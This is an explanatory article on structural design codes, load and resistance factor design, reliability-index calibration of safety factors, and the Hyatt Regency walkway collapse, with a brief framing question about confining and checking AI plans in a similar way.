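# Structural Design Codes and Safety Factors, and Whether AI Plans Could Be Confined and Checked in the Same Way

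## What is a structural design code, and what does it ask of a design?

A structural design code is a set of written rules for deciding whether a planned building or bridge will be strong and stiff enough. The rules set the loads a designer must assume, the formulas for calculating how much each part can bear, and the margin required between the two. They also limit the shapes, materials and connections to which the formulas apply. An engineer designing an office block in the United States uses a building code with the force of law, a standard that lists loads, and a specification for each material. Engineers in Europe use a family of standards called the Eurocodes.

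### One floor beam

A steel beam might span six metres between two columns and hold up a strip of office floor. The floor, furniture and people press down on it with, say, 10 kilonewtons per metre, about the weight of a small car on every metre. The beam bends most at mid-span, where the bending moment (the turning effect that bends the beam) is wL²/8 for an evenly spread load w on a span L. Here that is 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres. This moment is the load effect, Q, meaning what the loads produce inside the beam.

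Resistance, R, is the largest load effect that the beam can bear before it reaches a limit state. The American steel industry's shared glossary, AISC and AISI's *Standard Definitions for Use in the Design of Steel Structures* (2007), defines a limit state as a condition in which a structure becomes unfit for service. The floor beam has several strength limit states. Its steel can yield, which means that it stretches and does not spring back. The whole beam can buckle, swinging sideways and twisting between its supports. A thin flange (one of the flat plates along the top and bottom of an I-shaped beam) can crumple on its own. The beam also has serviceability limit states, in which it holds but sags enough to crack the plaster or make the floor bounce. The designer has to check each limit state that applies, and the lowest calculated strength governs.

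Designers can't know exactly how much load a floor will carry in thirty years or how strong the delivered steel will be, so they calculate with nominal values. The building code prescribes the nominal load. The nominal strength comes from a formula in the steel specification that uses the minimum yield stress the grade of steel has to meet. For I-shaped beams, the preferred American grade has a yield stress of 50,000 pounds per square inch (about 345 megapascals), according to Chaudhry (2026), in *Key Changes in the AISC 16th Ed. Manual and 2022 Specification*.

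If the formula gives the beam a nominal resistance of 75 kilonewton-metres, its factor of safety is 75/45, or 5/3. American codes relied on single factors like this until the 1960s, and steel designers may still use one. Bruce Ellingwood, the engineer who led the work on a replacement, recalls in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that a designer might keep the stress below 60 per cent of yield, which implies the same factor of 5/3. That number was a value judgement based on past experience, and no one knew what risk of failure it left.

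The newer format, load and resistance factor design (LRFD), splits that number up. As NIST sets it out, the condition is

γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + … ≤ φRₙ

Here Rₙ is the nominal strength, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the nominal effects of each kind of load. Each γ is a load factor that increases one kind of load, and φ is a resistance factor that reduces the strength. The weight of a concrete slab gets a smaller γ than the weight of a crowd standing on it, because the slab's weight is easier to predict. Committees derive these factors from statistics and from older designs that have performed well.

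AISC and AISI list what a safety factor has to account for: real strengths and loads that differ from the nominal ones, uncertainty in the analysis that turns loads into load effects, and "the manner and consequences of failure". The manner of failure depends partly on ductility, the ability to deform a long way without losing strength. After the outermost fibres of a steel beam reach the yield stress, the beam can take more moment until the whole depth of the section has yielded. By then it sags visibly, which gives people some time to notice and leave, and neighbouring members may have picked up part of the load. A cast-iron beam with the same calculated strength would snap without that warning.

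### What the rule books contain

American practice keeps the two sides of the LRFD condition in separate documents. The loads are in ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures* (2022). It covers dead load (the weight of the structure), live load (people and movable things), soil, flood, tsunami, snow, rain, ice, earthquake, wind and fire, and how to combine them. The material specifications cover strength: AISC 360 for steel, from the American Institute of Steel Construction, and ACI 318 for concrete, from the American Concrete Institute. Loads were separated from strength because in the 1970s each material's committee was moving towards its own probabilistic rules, and most buildings mix materials. Without shared loads, a concrete slab on steel beams would have had to satisfy two incompatible sets.

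AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2022), the current edition of the steel specification, is 780 pages long. Most of its chapters give strength formulas. Tension, compression, bending and shear each have their own chapter, and others cover combined forces and connections. Later chapters cover sag and vibration, fabrication and erection, and quality control and inspection.

Codes contain limits on form as well as formulas. The draft that AISC (2020) opened to public review before the current edition sorts beam sections by the width-to-thickness ratio of their plates. Sections with stocky plates are compact, those with thinner plates are noncompact, and those with very thin plates are slender. The class determines which checks apply. For bending, the designer must check an ordinary compact I-beam for yielding and sideways buckling. If the flanges are too thin to be compact,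 the designer must also check whether they crumple.

Codes also contain detailing rules, which specify how parts join and need not follow from any calculated load. For example, where the building code requires structural integrity, the same AISC draft requires the connection at a beam's end to withstand a pull along the beam of at least 10 kips (about 44 kilonewtons), even if the designer's calculations show no such pull.

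The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) sets a separate design code for bridges in the United States and published the code's first LRFD edition in 1994. *The Evolution of Structural Design Specifications in the United States* (Pierce, 2015) explains that bridges generally need larger safety factors than buildings because they are exposed to the weather and their traffic loads vary more than floor loads. The Eurocodes and the codes of Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Africa use load combinations similar to the American ones.

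### From committee to building site

Committees of engineers write these documents, under procedures that the American National Standards Institute accredits. The steel committee has 45 members: a third from industry, a third from consulting firms and a third from a "general interest" group, which includes researchers. According to Chaudhry, two thirds of the members must take part in a ballot and three quarters must approve. The draft then goes out for 45 days of public review, and the committee has to address every comment. ASCE revises its load standard every six years and issues supplements in between.

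A standard of this kind has no legal force until a government adopts it. Governments usually do so by adopting the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that the International Code Council (ICC) revises every three years and that incorporates the load and material standards by reference. Anyone may propose changes. Committees hear the proposals in the first two years, and the third year includes public comment hearings and an online vote by government officials. Trade groups work hard to influence the outcome. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) reports in *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) that it got the result it wanted on 85 per cent of the proposals affecting residential construction. ACI (2026) describes bringing its members to three rounds of hearings to keep opponents from modifying its new concrete code. The final text is negotiated as well as technical,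 so the level of safety it requires partly reflects what people were willing to pay for.

In late 2026 the current load standard is ASCE 7-22 and the current steel specification is AISC 360-22. The newest concrete code is ACI 318-25. The 2027 IBC, which the ICC scheduled for release in mid-October 2026, adopts it without changes. The code that applies to a particular building may be much older. MiTek's *Master I Code Adoption Chart* (2026) lists eight states on the 2024 IBC, 26 on the 2021 edition and six on the 2018 edition as of April 2026. Kentucky uses the 2015 edition, and Indiana and Texas use the 2012 edition. Seven states leave the choice to local governments or individual agencies. American Samoa still uses the 1964 Uniform Building Code.

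In Florida, the edition of the building code in effect on the day of the permit application governs the work for the life of the permit. A new edition takes effect on 31 December 2026, and Miami-Dade County has set a deadline of 4 p.m. on 30 December for online applications under the current one, according to National Law Review's *New Florida Building Code Edition Takes Effect Dec. 31, 2026*. Drawings that comply before the deadline may need to be redrawn if the application is submitted after it, even though the building is the same. Compliance means that a design meets the rules of a particular edition, which is only evidence that the building will stand.

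An engineer of record takes responsibility for the design, and the local building department reviews the drawings before it issues a permit. The department checks, among other things, that the designer has assumed the right loads. Inspectors then check the work during construction. Engineers now do much of the calculation in software. Pierce thinks that the load rules have grown so elaborate that designing without a computer is impractical, and that less experienced engineers find it harder to notice when a result looks wrong. His worry is fair because the review depends on people who can still recognize that a beam is too small.

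### What the calculation can get wrong

Codes matter this much because a structure's safety depends on a calculation made in advance. A car maker can crash prototypes, but a bridge is built only once, and nobody will load it to collapse to measure its strength. Laboratories do test beams, bolts and steel samples, but for the finished structure, NIST notes that civil engineers rely on analysis far more than other fields do, because their projects are too large and too individual to test. The methods of analysis are themselves "no more than models of reality", and the calculation can go wrong in several ways.

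Some of the uncertainty comes from natural variation. Two beams of the same grade from the same mill differ slightly in strength, and two offices of the same size hold different amounts of paper. Measurement can describe this variation but cannot remove it.

Scarce data is another problem, especially for rare events, because few records go back far enough. ASCE 7 used to base flood loads on the 100-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. Over fifty years, a structure would have a 39 per cent chance of facing at least one such flood, if the years are independent. In 2023 ASCE moved to the 500-year flood (Stormwater, *ASCE updates ASCE/SEI 7-22 standard to protect against 500-year flood events*, 2023), which lowers that chance to about 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the flood estimate is correct and that the climate does not change. The wind maps in ASCE 7-22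 use only historical records, although most structures last 50 to 100 years and climate scientists expect hurricanes to grow stronger. According to the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), work is under way on a chapter about future conditions for the 2028 edition.

Model error is the gap between what a calculation predicts and what the real structure does that would remain even with perfect data. For example, designers often treat the bolted end of a floor beam as a free hinge, although the bolts resist some rotation. Older codes assumed that structures stay elastic (able to spring back to their original shape) until they fail, which is seldom true.

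Gross error is a plain human mistake, such as a misread drawing, a missing row of bolts, or a library moved onto a floor meant for desks. Design codes can contain such mistakes too. AISC's *Revision and Errata List* (2025) replaces a wrong symbol in a strength equation for beams, corrects a resistance factor, and lowers the required tension for one size of bolt from 72 to 61 kilonewtons, all in a specification published in 2022.

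Some hazards are missing from the calculation because nobody thought of them or considered them serious. After a series of disasters between 1969 and 1978, including Hurricane Camille and the San Fernando earthquake, investigators examined the damage and, according to NIST, found a number of deficiencies in the safety provisions then in use. The rule that beam ends must resist a pulling force offers modest protection against such hazards. It makes the frame harder to pull apart without specifying what might pull on it.

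### Confinement and margin

Codes guard against these errors in two ways, through margin and confinement. Margin is the capacity a design has beyond what it needs, and the factors γ, φ and the factor of safety all create it. Confinement means permitting only designs within a validated design space, meaning the forms, materials and sizes for which tests or long service support the rules. The two are easily confused because an ordinary building has both. An AI system's plan might have only one, so they need to be distinguished before asking whether such plans could be checked in the same way.

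A code confines designs less visibly than it checks them, because few clauses forbid a form outright. The preface to the previous steel specification, AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016), states that the document is based on "past successful usage" and gives criteria for "routine use", not for problems that engineers rarely meet. The detailed provisions also limit what the code covers. For example, a designer who wants a connection that is neither a free hinge nor fully rigid has to take its behaviour from the technical literature, or establish it by analysis or experiment.

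The floor beam has a load effect of 45 kilonewton-metres and a calculated resistance to yielding of 75. Suppose the designer checked only for yielding and chose flanges so thin that they crumple at 30. The calculated factor of safety is still 5/3, but the beam fails under its everyday load. A factor of 5/3 is enough only if the real strength is at least 60 per cent of the calculated one, and this beam's is 40 per cent. A factor of 2.5 would have been just enough, but anyone setting the factor by the yielding formula would have had no reason to choose it. The limits on plate thickness address this by requiring a thin-flanged beam to pass a set of checks that includes crumpling.

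A tested form is also not enough by itself to make a beam safe. If the beam has stocky flanges of the most familiar proportions but a calculated resistance of exactly 45, every formula describes it well, yet one heavy filing cabinet or one weak batch of steel is enough to bring it past its limit.

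## How are safety factors and load factors set?

The factor of 5/3 in the floor beam example comes from allowable stress design, a format that keeps the stress from everyday loads below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material fails. The fraction differed between materials, reflecting the profession's sense of how much each one varied. Special Publication 577 of the National Bureau of Standards, *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), lists 66 per cent of yield for compact steel beams in bending, 50 per cent for the reinforcing bars in concrete under the 1951 code, and 20 to 25 per cent of the strength of small, clear specimens for timber.

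The factors generally fell over about a century, according to NIST, and this trial and error worked as long as building methods changed slowly enough for committees to learn from failures. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), a survey of British codes, contrasts stresses calculated to within 0.01 per cent with the margin of 50 to 100 per cent that engineers then add.

The same safety factor could also leave two structures with different chances of failure. Suppose two concrete roofs must carry the same snow, one a heavy slab on beams and the other a thin folded plate. The load on the heavy roof is mostly its own weight, which the designer can predict closely, while the load on the thin roof is mostly snow, which is harder to predict. If both are designed to the same allowable stresses, the thin roof is more likely to fail.

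A single safety factor works worst where one load offsets another. The National Bureau of Standards gives the example of a tower whose weight puts 400 pounds per square inch (psi) of compression on the windward side of its base, while the design wind puts 500 psi of tension on the same spot. The net tension is 100 psi and the material can take 200, so the factor of safety appears to be 2. But if the wind load is 20 per cent higher than expected, its tension rises to 600 psi and the net tension reaches the material's limit of 200. Engineers have attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect. Using separate factors for weight and wind reveals the problem. If the designer counts on only 0.9 of the weight and allows for 1.3 times the wind, the net tension is 650 − 360 = 290 psi, which exceeds the limit, so the design fails the check.

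### From a factor to a distribution

Engineers began to use several factors before they had the statistics to set them, and chose the values by intuition. In *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), Theodore Galambos traces the idea of using several factors to the 1950s, when Alfred Pugsley proposed it in England, Soviet engineers wrote a specification based on it, and American concrete engineers were discussing what became their own load and strength factors.

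A. M. Freudenthal set out the theory in a series of papers from the same decade onwards. He argued in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) that the safety factor is a statistical distribution, because it is strength divided by load and both vary. A single value such as 5/3 can only mark the centre of that distribution. Freudenthal wanted to replace the factor with the probability of failure.

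To calculate that probability, however, an engineer needs the full shape of both distributions, including the tails, which represent unusually weak beams and unusually heavy loads. Records seldom cover these extremes. C. Allin Cornell's 1969 proposal for a probability-based code used a method that needs only the average and standard deviation of each quantity. Canada issued the first steel specification based on this approach in 1974, and Mayasandra Ravindra and Galambos published a version for American steel design in 1978.

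Their version still lacked load factors that the committees for other materials would share. In the summer of 1979, Bruce Ellingwood brought Galambos, Cornell and the concrete specialist James MacGregor to the National Bureau of Standards to work out these factors, and their work produced Special Publication 577. The American load standard adopted the factors in 1982 and, according to NIST, kept them essentially unchanged through the 1998 edition.

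### The reliability index

The designer works only with the LRFD condition, Σ γᵢQᵢ ≤ φRₙ. The committees use probability theory to set the values of γ and φ, so the designer doesn't need to use it.

A part reaches its limit state when its real strength R is less than the real load effect Q, or in other words when ln(R/Q) is below zero. The reliability index, β, measures how far the average case is from that point:

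β = ln(R̄/Q̄) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

The bars denote averages. V, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the average, so a V_R of 0.13 means that strengths have a standard deviation of 13 per cent of their average. When the scatter is small, the numerator is close to the average of ln(R/Q) and the denominator is close to its standard deviation, so β is roughly the number of standard deviations between the average case and the limit state. Galambos gives 2 to 6 as the typical range for β. Each extra unit lowers the probability of reaching the limit state by very roughly a factor of ten.

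Rearranging the formula gives the margin that a given β requires. With V_R at 0.13 and V_Q at 0.11, a β of 3 needs an average strength 1.67 times the average load effect. If V_Q rises to 0.25 because the load is mostly snow or people, the ratio has to be 2.3, so a single factor of safety can't be right for both cases.

The value of β also depends on how the engineer sets up the calculation. The team at the National Bureau of Standards tried several versions on one steel beam under a fixed bending moment. When they measured the gap as a plain difference, R − Q, they got 3.97 working in moments and 4.28 working in stresses. The logarithmic formula gave about 5.25 both ways. For the code, they used a more elaborate method that finds the "design point", the point on the boundary of failure that lies the fewest standard deviations from the averages. This method gave 5.14, and it can also account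 for the shape of each distribution, such as the long upper tail of a wind load. The team called the resulting failure probabilities "notional" and used β to compare designs.

### Where the average strength comes from

To find β, the committee needs the average real strength of a part whose nominal strength is Rₙ. Galambos builds it from three ratios:

R̄ = Rₙ × P × M × F

P, for "professional", measures model error as the strength found in a test divided by the strength the formula predicts. M, for material, is the actual yield stress divided by the specified one. F, for fabrication, is the actual size of the cross-section, as it affects bending strength, divided by the handbook size. The scatter of the three combines as V_R = √(V_P² + V_M² + V_F²).

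In 41 tests of compact steel beams that run continuously over several supports, P averaged 1.06 with a V of 0.07, so the beams were on average 6 per cent stronger than the theory predicted. M averages 1.05 with a V of 0.10, and F averages 1.00 with a V of 0.05. Average strength is then 1.06 × 1.05 × 1.00 = 1.11 times nominal, and V_R is 0.13, with more of the scatter coming from the steel than from the theory.

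Other parts behave less predictably. For plate girders (deep beams welded from plates) in shear, V_P is 0.11. The National Bureau of Standards found that concrete beams without stirrups, the steel hoops that resist shear, had an average shear strength of 93 per cent of nominal, with a total V of 0.21. The formula slightly overestimated their strength on average, and the resistance factor had to make up for it. Engineers could learn this only by testing beams of that kind, so they can give P a value only for forms that laboratories have already loaded to failure.

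Even with tests, some of the numbers are partly a matter of judgement. Galambos acknowledges this about his own values and describes them as the best that a number of experienced people could agree on. Laboratory specimens are also made and measured more carefully than beams on a building site. The team at the National Bureau of Standards therefore added a separate allowance to V for uncertainty in the estimates. Where data were lacking, it was willing to estimate V from the range in which engineers expected about 95 per cent of values to fall.

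### A two-span beam

Galambos applies the formula to a steel floor beam that runs over two 28-foot spans, with beams spaced 32 feet apart. The floor's dead load is 57.5 pounds per square foot. Its basic live load is 50, which the load standard reduces to 30 because people and furniture are unlikely to crowd all of a large area at once. On average, the dead load produces a bending moment of 1,559 kip-inches in the beam and the live load produces 775, for a total of 2,333 after rounding (a kip is 1,000 pounds). The dead load's V of 0.10 and the live load's V of 0.25 combine to give a V_Q of 0.11.

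He then designs the beam three times. The first design follows the allowable stress rules in Part 1 of the 1978 steel specification. The second follows the plastic design rules in Part 2. This older format multiplies all loads by 1.7 and compares them with the strength of the fully yielded beam. The third follows the LRFD rules then in draft, with load factors of 1.2 on dead load and 1.6 on live load, and a φ of 0.85.

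For the first design, the paper gives an average strength of 1.17 × 144 × 36 = 6,065 kip-inches, where 144 cubic inches is the beam's plastic section modulus (a measure of its bending capacity) and 36 kips per square inch is the specified yield stress. Then

β = ln(6,065/2,333) / √(0.13² + 0.11²) = 5.6

The 1.17 appears to be a mistake. The paper's values of P, M and F multiply to 1.11, and its table of strength statistics also gives 1.11 for this type of beam. The table below has both sets of results.

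| Design method | Weight of beam chosen (pounds per foot) | β as printed, with 1.17 | β recalculated, with 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowable stress, 1978 | 62 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Plastic design, 1978 | 50 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Draft LRFD, 1981 | 50 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The slip changes neither the ranking nor Galambos's conclusion that the allowable stress design is conservative compared with the other two. But it shows how sensitive the method is, because a 5 per cent error in average strength moves β by 0.3 and changes the notional probability of failure about threefold.

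The allowable stress beam is 24 per cent heavier mainly because the method sizes it for the elastic moment over the middle support, wL²/8, reduced by a tenth. In a real ductile beam, the steel over the support yields and the spans carry more of the load, so the beam needs a moment capacity of only wL²/11.66. Plastic design and LRFD both account for this reserve. They require section moduli of 101 and 99 cubic inches respectively, and the same rolled beam, with a modulus of 101 cubic inches, satisfies both.

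### Calibration

The team at the National Bureau of Standards used existing practice to decide how large β should be, because the formula for β does not determine this. In this process, called calibration, they first calculated β over a range of load ratios for designs in steel, concrete, aluminium, masonry and laminated timber that just met the codes of 1979.

The values of β varied widely. Under dead and live load, β was 2.5 for typical steel beams and 2.8 for concrete beams. With snow as the variable load, it was 2.9 for steel and 3.1 for concrete. Concrete beams with minimum stirrups had a β of only 2.0 in shear. For a brick wall in compression, β was 4.7 if no inspector had checked the workmanship and 7.4 if one had, because inspected brick walls were on average more than five times as strong as the masonry rules assumed. Where wind dominated, β fell towards 2. For a steel beam under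 earthquake load, it was 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles.

Many beams and columns had values between 2.5 and 3.0, and the profession generally considered such designs satisfactory. The team then set targets of 3.0 for gravity loads (dead load with live load or snow), 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes.

Then the team fitted factors to the targets. To hit a β of 3.0 exactly, the load factors would have to change with the proportion of live to dead load, and no designer would put up with that. A fixed set of factors therefore misses the target a little in most cases. The team looked for the set that minimized

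Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ,target − Rᵢ,code)²

For each load situation i, Rᵢ,target is the nominal strength that would give the target β, and Rᵢ,code is the nominal strength that the fixed factors require. The weight pᵢ is how common the situation is. For steel, the team gave the largest weight (35 per cent) to floors whose live load is twice the dead load. For concrete, which is heavier, they gave the largest weight (45 per cent) to floors whose live load is half the dead load. These weights were the team's best estimates and were not based on extensive data. Squaring the difference penalizes a beam that is too strong as much as one that is too weak.

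The team set the final load factors partly by judgment. Its calculations gave a best dead load factor of about 1.10, because engineers can predict a structure's weight so well, but the team doubted that the profession would accept so low a number and fixed it at 1.2. With that factor chosen, the calculations gave a live load factor of 2.10 and a φ of 0.96 for steel beams, and 1.83 and 0.87 for concrete beams with the stronger grade of reinforcement. The team wanted a single factor for live load and snow across all materials. Both 1.6 and 1.7 worked, and it chose 1.6 to leave the material committees a little more freedom. The basic combination became 1.2 times dead load plus 1.6 times live load.

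Each material's committee still had to choose φ. Galambos's formula can roughly illustrate the choice for a steel beam on two supports whose nominal live load effect equals its nominal dead load effect, D. If φ is 0.85, the beam needs a nominal strength of (1.2 + 1.6)D/0.85, or 3.29D. Such beams average 1.07 times their nominal strength, or 3.52D. Dead loads average 5 per cent more than nominal, so the average load effect is 1.05D + D, or 2.05D. V_R and V_Q are both about 0.13, so the formula gives a β of 2.9, close to the target.

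However, the National Bureau of Standards had put the best φ for steel beams at 0.78, and with that value the simple formula gives this beam a β of about 3.4. The difference is probably because the Bureau's method includes the long upper tail of the live load. A β of 3 by one method is not quite the same as a β of 3 by another, so a committee has to use the same method for old and new designs.

With φ at 0.85, LRFD gives an overall factor of safety of 1.53 when the dead load is three times the live load, and 1.76 when the proportions are reversed. The old factor of 5/3 lies between them. LRFD kept the overall strength of buildings roughly the same, but required somewhat less strength in structures with predictable loads and somewhat more in structures with unpredictable ones.

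Combinations of several variable loads needed another rule, because the worst wind in fifty years is unlikely to coincide with the heaviest floor load. Older codes raised the allowable stress by a third to account for this. The team instead assumed that one load is at its lifetime peak while the others have ordinary values, which led to 1.2 times dead load plus 1.3 times wind load plus 0.5 times live load. Earthquake loads needed a factor of 1.5 because they vary more, with a coefficient of variation (V) above 1.00, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for wind.

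### Past practice as the standard

Because the values for wind and earthquakes were low, the team listed four ways the profession could respond. It could show that the usual wind and earthquake calculations overstate the danger, show that buildings have more safety under gravity loads than they need, explain why less safety is appropriate for wind and earthquakes, or raise the factors. The team saw arguments for and against each option, left the debate to the profession, and kept the existing levels because structures did not seem to be having problems. The team suggested that cladding takes some of the wind load and that stronger members help weaker ones, neither of which the calculation includes.

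This is a sensible reason to trust calibration, but only as long as new buildings have the same hidden strength as the old ones. A committee that takes its target from buildings that have stood up is also relying on whatever else helped keep them standing, including strength that nobody calculated. A bare frame with light glass walls and a calculated β of 2.5 may be less safe than the older building that supplied the target.

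A good safety record also cannot show whether a committee has been too cautious. If failures are very rare, a β near 3 was enough, but a lower value might have been too. Cost does not settle the matter either. Calgaro (2011), in *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes*, observes that simple economic optimization has often produced safety factors too low to be acceptable, because people's aversion to a risk grows faster than the risk itself. Calgaro, who chaired the European committee responsible for the Eurocodes, describes choosing a safety level as, within limits, an arbitrary political decision.

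### Bridges and the Eurocodes

American bridge engineers calibrated their code in the same way but chose a higher target. Dennis Mertz explains in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) that the developers analysed a sample of bridges designed to the previous rules and found an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 for a single member. This corresponds to a β of 3.5, which became the target for the 1994 code. Some short-span bridges in service had a β of only 1.5, a failure probability of about 6 in 100, and engineers did not consider them unsafe. These figures are for individual girders. The whole bridge is considerably safer than its weakest member, because when a ductile girder softens, the concrete deck can pass its load to the neighbouring girders. Mertz concludes that the level of safety is still relatively subjective.

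Under the Eurocodes, the designer applies partial factors to the loads and to the material properties, then checks that the design load effect does not exceed the design resistance (E_d ≤ R_d). The European material factors depend on whether the material is concrete or steel, whereas the American φ depends on the type of behaviour, such as bending or shear. The National Bureau of Standards compared the two approaches using the European model code for concrete, which divided the strength of concrete by 1.5 and that of reinforcing steel by 1.15. Separate material factors work well for any mixture of the two materials. But they are the same for bending and shear, so they cannot easily account for the model error of a particular formula. Partly for this reason, the team recommended φ.

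Calgaro gives the Eurocode target as a reliability index (β) of 3.8 over 50 years. He adds that the factors are only partly calibrated using reliability methods, and that each country can adjust them. The Eurocodes also sort structures by the consequences of failure. Grandstands and concert halls are in the highest class, homes and offices in the middle one, and farm sheds and greenhouses in the lowest.

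| Code and loads | Target β | Notional chance that a member reaches its limit state | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US buildings, gravity loads | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 50 years |
| US buildings, with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 | 50 years |
| US buildings, with earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 | 50 years |
| US highway bridges | 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 | 75 years |
| Eurocodes | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 50 years |

The chances in the table follow from β if the scatter has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Calgaro points out that a calculated probability of failure varies considerably with the data and assumptions behind it. The committees used different ones, so the table does not show that a European office block is many times safer than an American one.

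The data behind the factors also become outdated. The bridge calibration used an Ontario survey that mostly weighed trucks that looked heavily loaded, and assumed that one in fifteen heavy trucks crosses beside another. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, note that the statistics date from the 1970s and early 1980s. They recalculated the factors from the design point, the most likely combination of load and strength at failure, and recommended a new set that they say gives more consistent reliability.

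The original bridge calibration covered the strength of girder bridges with spans of up to about 61 metres. It did not cover segmental bridges, which builders assemble from short concrete sections and hold together with tensioned steel cables. In spring 2026, 32 years after the first edition of the bridge code, ASPIRE's *Calibration of Rating Factors for Segmental Bridges* described a project to set factors for these bridges. The project, published as NCHRP Report 1128, concentrates on the limit state that controls cracking in the concrete and ties load ratings to target values of β.

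## Which errors does the margin cover, and which does it miss?

A β of 3.0, the American target for gravity loads, corresponds to a 1 in 740 chance that a member reaches its limit state in 50 years. This probability is notional. It comes from a formula and helps engineers compare designs, but it doesn't predict how many failures they will see. If it did, a city with 1,000 office towers of 1,000 beams each, all just meeting the target, would have about 27 beams reach their limit state each year, which is far more than cities actually lose.

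The formula is probably too pessimistic for ordinary beams, because slabs and partitions take some of the load, designers round up to the next size that the mill rolls, and a ductile beam at its limit state usually sags instead of falling. It is too optimistic in other respects, because it includes only errors that engineers have measured or estimated, such as scatter in loads, steel strength and dimensions, and the model error found in laboratory tests. It doesn't account for a missing row of bolts or a hazard that nobody listed.

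Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, divides hazards into those that designers foresee and deal with, those that are known in principle but that designers overlook or ignore, and those that nobody could have foreseen. A failure probability covers at most part of the first group, because his list of foreseeable hazards includes design errors, miscommunication and lack of maintenance, and he thinks methods for estimating human error are still far from fitting into structural calculations. He considers completely unknown hazards very rare and worries more about forgotten and underestimated ones.

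An invented example shows how much the omission of gross error can matter. Suppose that scatter alone gives a structure a 1 in 14,000 chance of failing in 50 years, which is the Eurocode target. Suppose also that one design in 1,000 contains a serious undetected mistake, and that one such mistake in ten brings the structure down. Mistakes then add a chance of 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1 in 5,800. If the code committee raises β from 3.8 to 4.8, the chance of failure from scatter drops to 1 in 1.3 million, but the total improves only to about 1 in 9,900. (This assumes that the extra margin rescues none of the mistaken designs, although in practice it would rescue some.)

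Human error is the usual cause of structural failures. Britain's Bragg committee, which examined collapses of temporary works in the 1970s, found that hardly any came from a problem beyond the technology of the day. Matousek and Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), a larger study of failures from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, covered 800 cases, according to *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures*. Because such surveys start from failures, they can estimate what share began with a mistake, but not how many mistakes do no harm. A high share of human error also doesn't prove that the safety factors are too small. If the factors are large enough, scatter will rarely cause a failure, and mistakes will cause most of the failures that remain.

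### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, about a year after the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City opened, two walkways fell into its lobby, killing 113 people and injuring 186. The National Bureau of Standards report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), gives enough figures to work out how much of the margin each mistake used up.

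The fourth-floor walkway hung from the roof on six steel rods, with the second-floor walkway directly below it. The rods passed through hollow box beams, each made of two steel channels welded together, and a nut and washer under each beam held it up. The approved drawings showed long rods running from the roof through both sets of beams, so each nut would carry only its own walkway. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the upper beam and the other from the upper beam to the lower. The second-floor walkway now hung from the fourth-floor walkway, and the nuts under the upper beams had to carry both.

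The design load at each connection, including a dense crowd, was 20.3 kips for one walkway and 40.7 kips for two. The steel rules of the time had a factor of safety of about 5/3, so a connection that met the code should have carried about 68 kips before it failed. Marshall and colleagues estimated that the greatest load on any of these connections during the collapse was 31 per cent of the strength expected under the code, or about 21 kips.

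Even as originally drawn, before the change of rods, the connection would have had only about 60 per cent of the expected strength.

| Arrangement | Design load (kips) | Strength expected with a factor of 5/3 (kips) | Approximate real strength (kips) | Real factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long rod, as approved | 20.3 | 34 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Two short rods, as built | 40.7 | 68 | 21 | 0.5 |

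The original design had therefore already used up the whole margin, and the change of rods then doubled the load. The weighed debris averaged 17,750 pounds per span of walkway, so the two walkways alone put nearly 18 kips on each middle connection. Each connection could carry about 3 kips more, the weight of some 20 people. The investigators estimated from a videotape shot minutes before the collapse that 63 people were on the two walkways.

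The ordinary variation in loads and material strength that committees measure when they calibrate safety factors played almost no part in the collapse. The walkways weighed 8 per cent more than their nominal weight, which any load factor would cover. Samples from the box beams yielded at about 42,000 to 47,000 pounds per square inch, although the grade of steel required only 36,000. The investigators concluded that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role in starting the collapse.

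A connection with 31 per cent of its expected strength needs a factor of safety of 1/0.31, or 3.2, to carry its full design load, and 5.4 to have the usual margin left over as well. A committee that required 3.2 everywhere would make designers provide nearly twice the usual strength in every beam and bolt to protect against a mistake that few of them make.

Even then, a larger factor would have helped only if someone had calculated the connection's strength properly. The connection was not among those the steel manual suggests, and it lacked the stiffeners or bearing plates that normally spread such a concentrated load. According to Marshall and colleagues, without tests or a validated formula, nobody could be reasonably certain how much load it could carry. Confining the design to the manual's connections would have dealt with the original weakness much more cheaply than a factor of 3.2.

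The rods show how an ordinary margin can cover an error. The code allowed each rod to carry 21.3 kips, enough for one walkway. After the change, the upper rods had a design load of 40.7 kips and no longer complied. But a rod of that size would not yield until about 35 kips, and the load that evening was about 21 kips. The rods survived the same doubling of load as the connections because they had started with their full margin and the walkways were far from full.

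### Should a probability replace the factor?

Freudenthal wanted to replace the factor of safety with the probability of failure, which he argued in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* is the only rational quantitative measure of safety. He also wanted designers to consider how long a structure has to last, and thought designing for an infinite life was as unrealistic as designing for zero risk. A probability can also distinguish a frame with spare members from one that depends on every member, even if each member has the same factor of safety in both frames.

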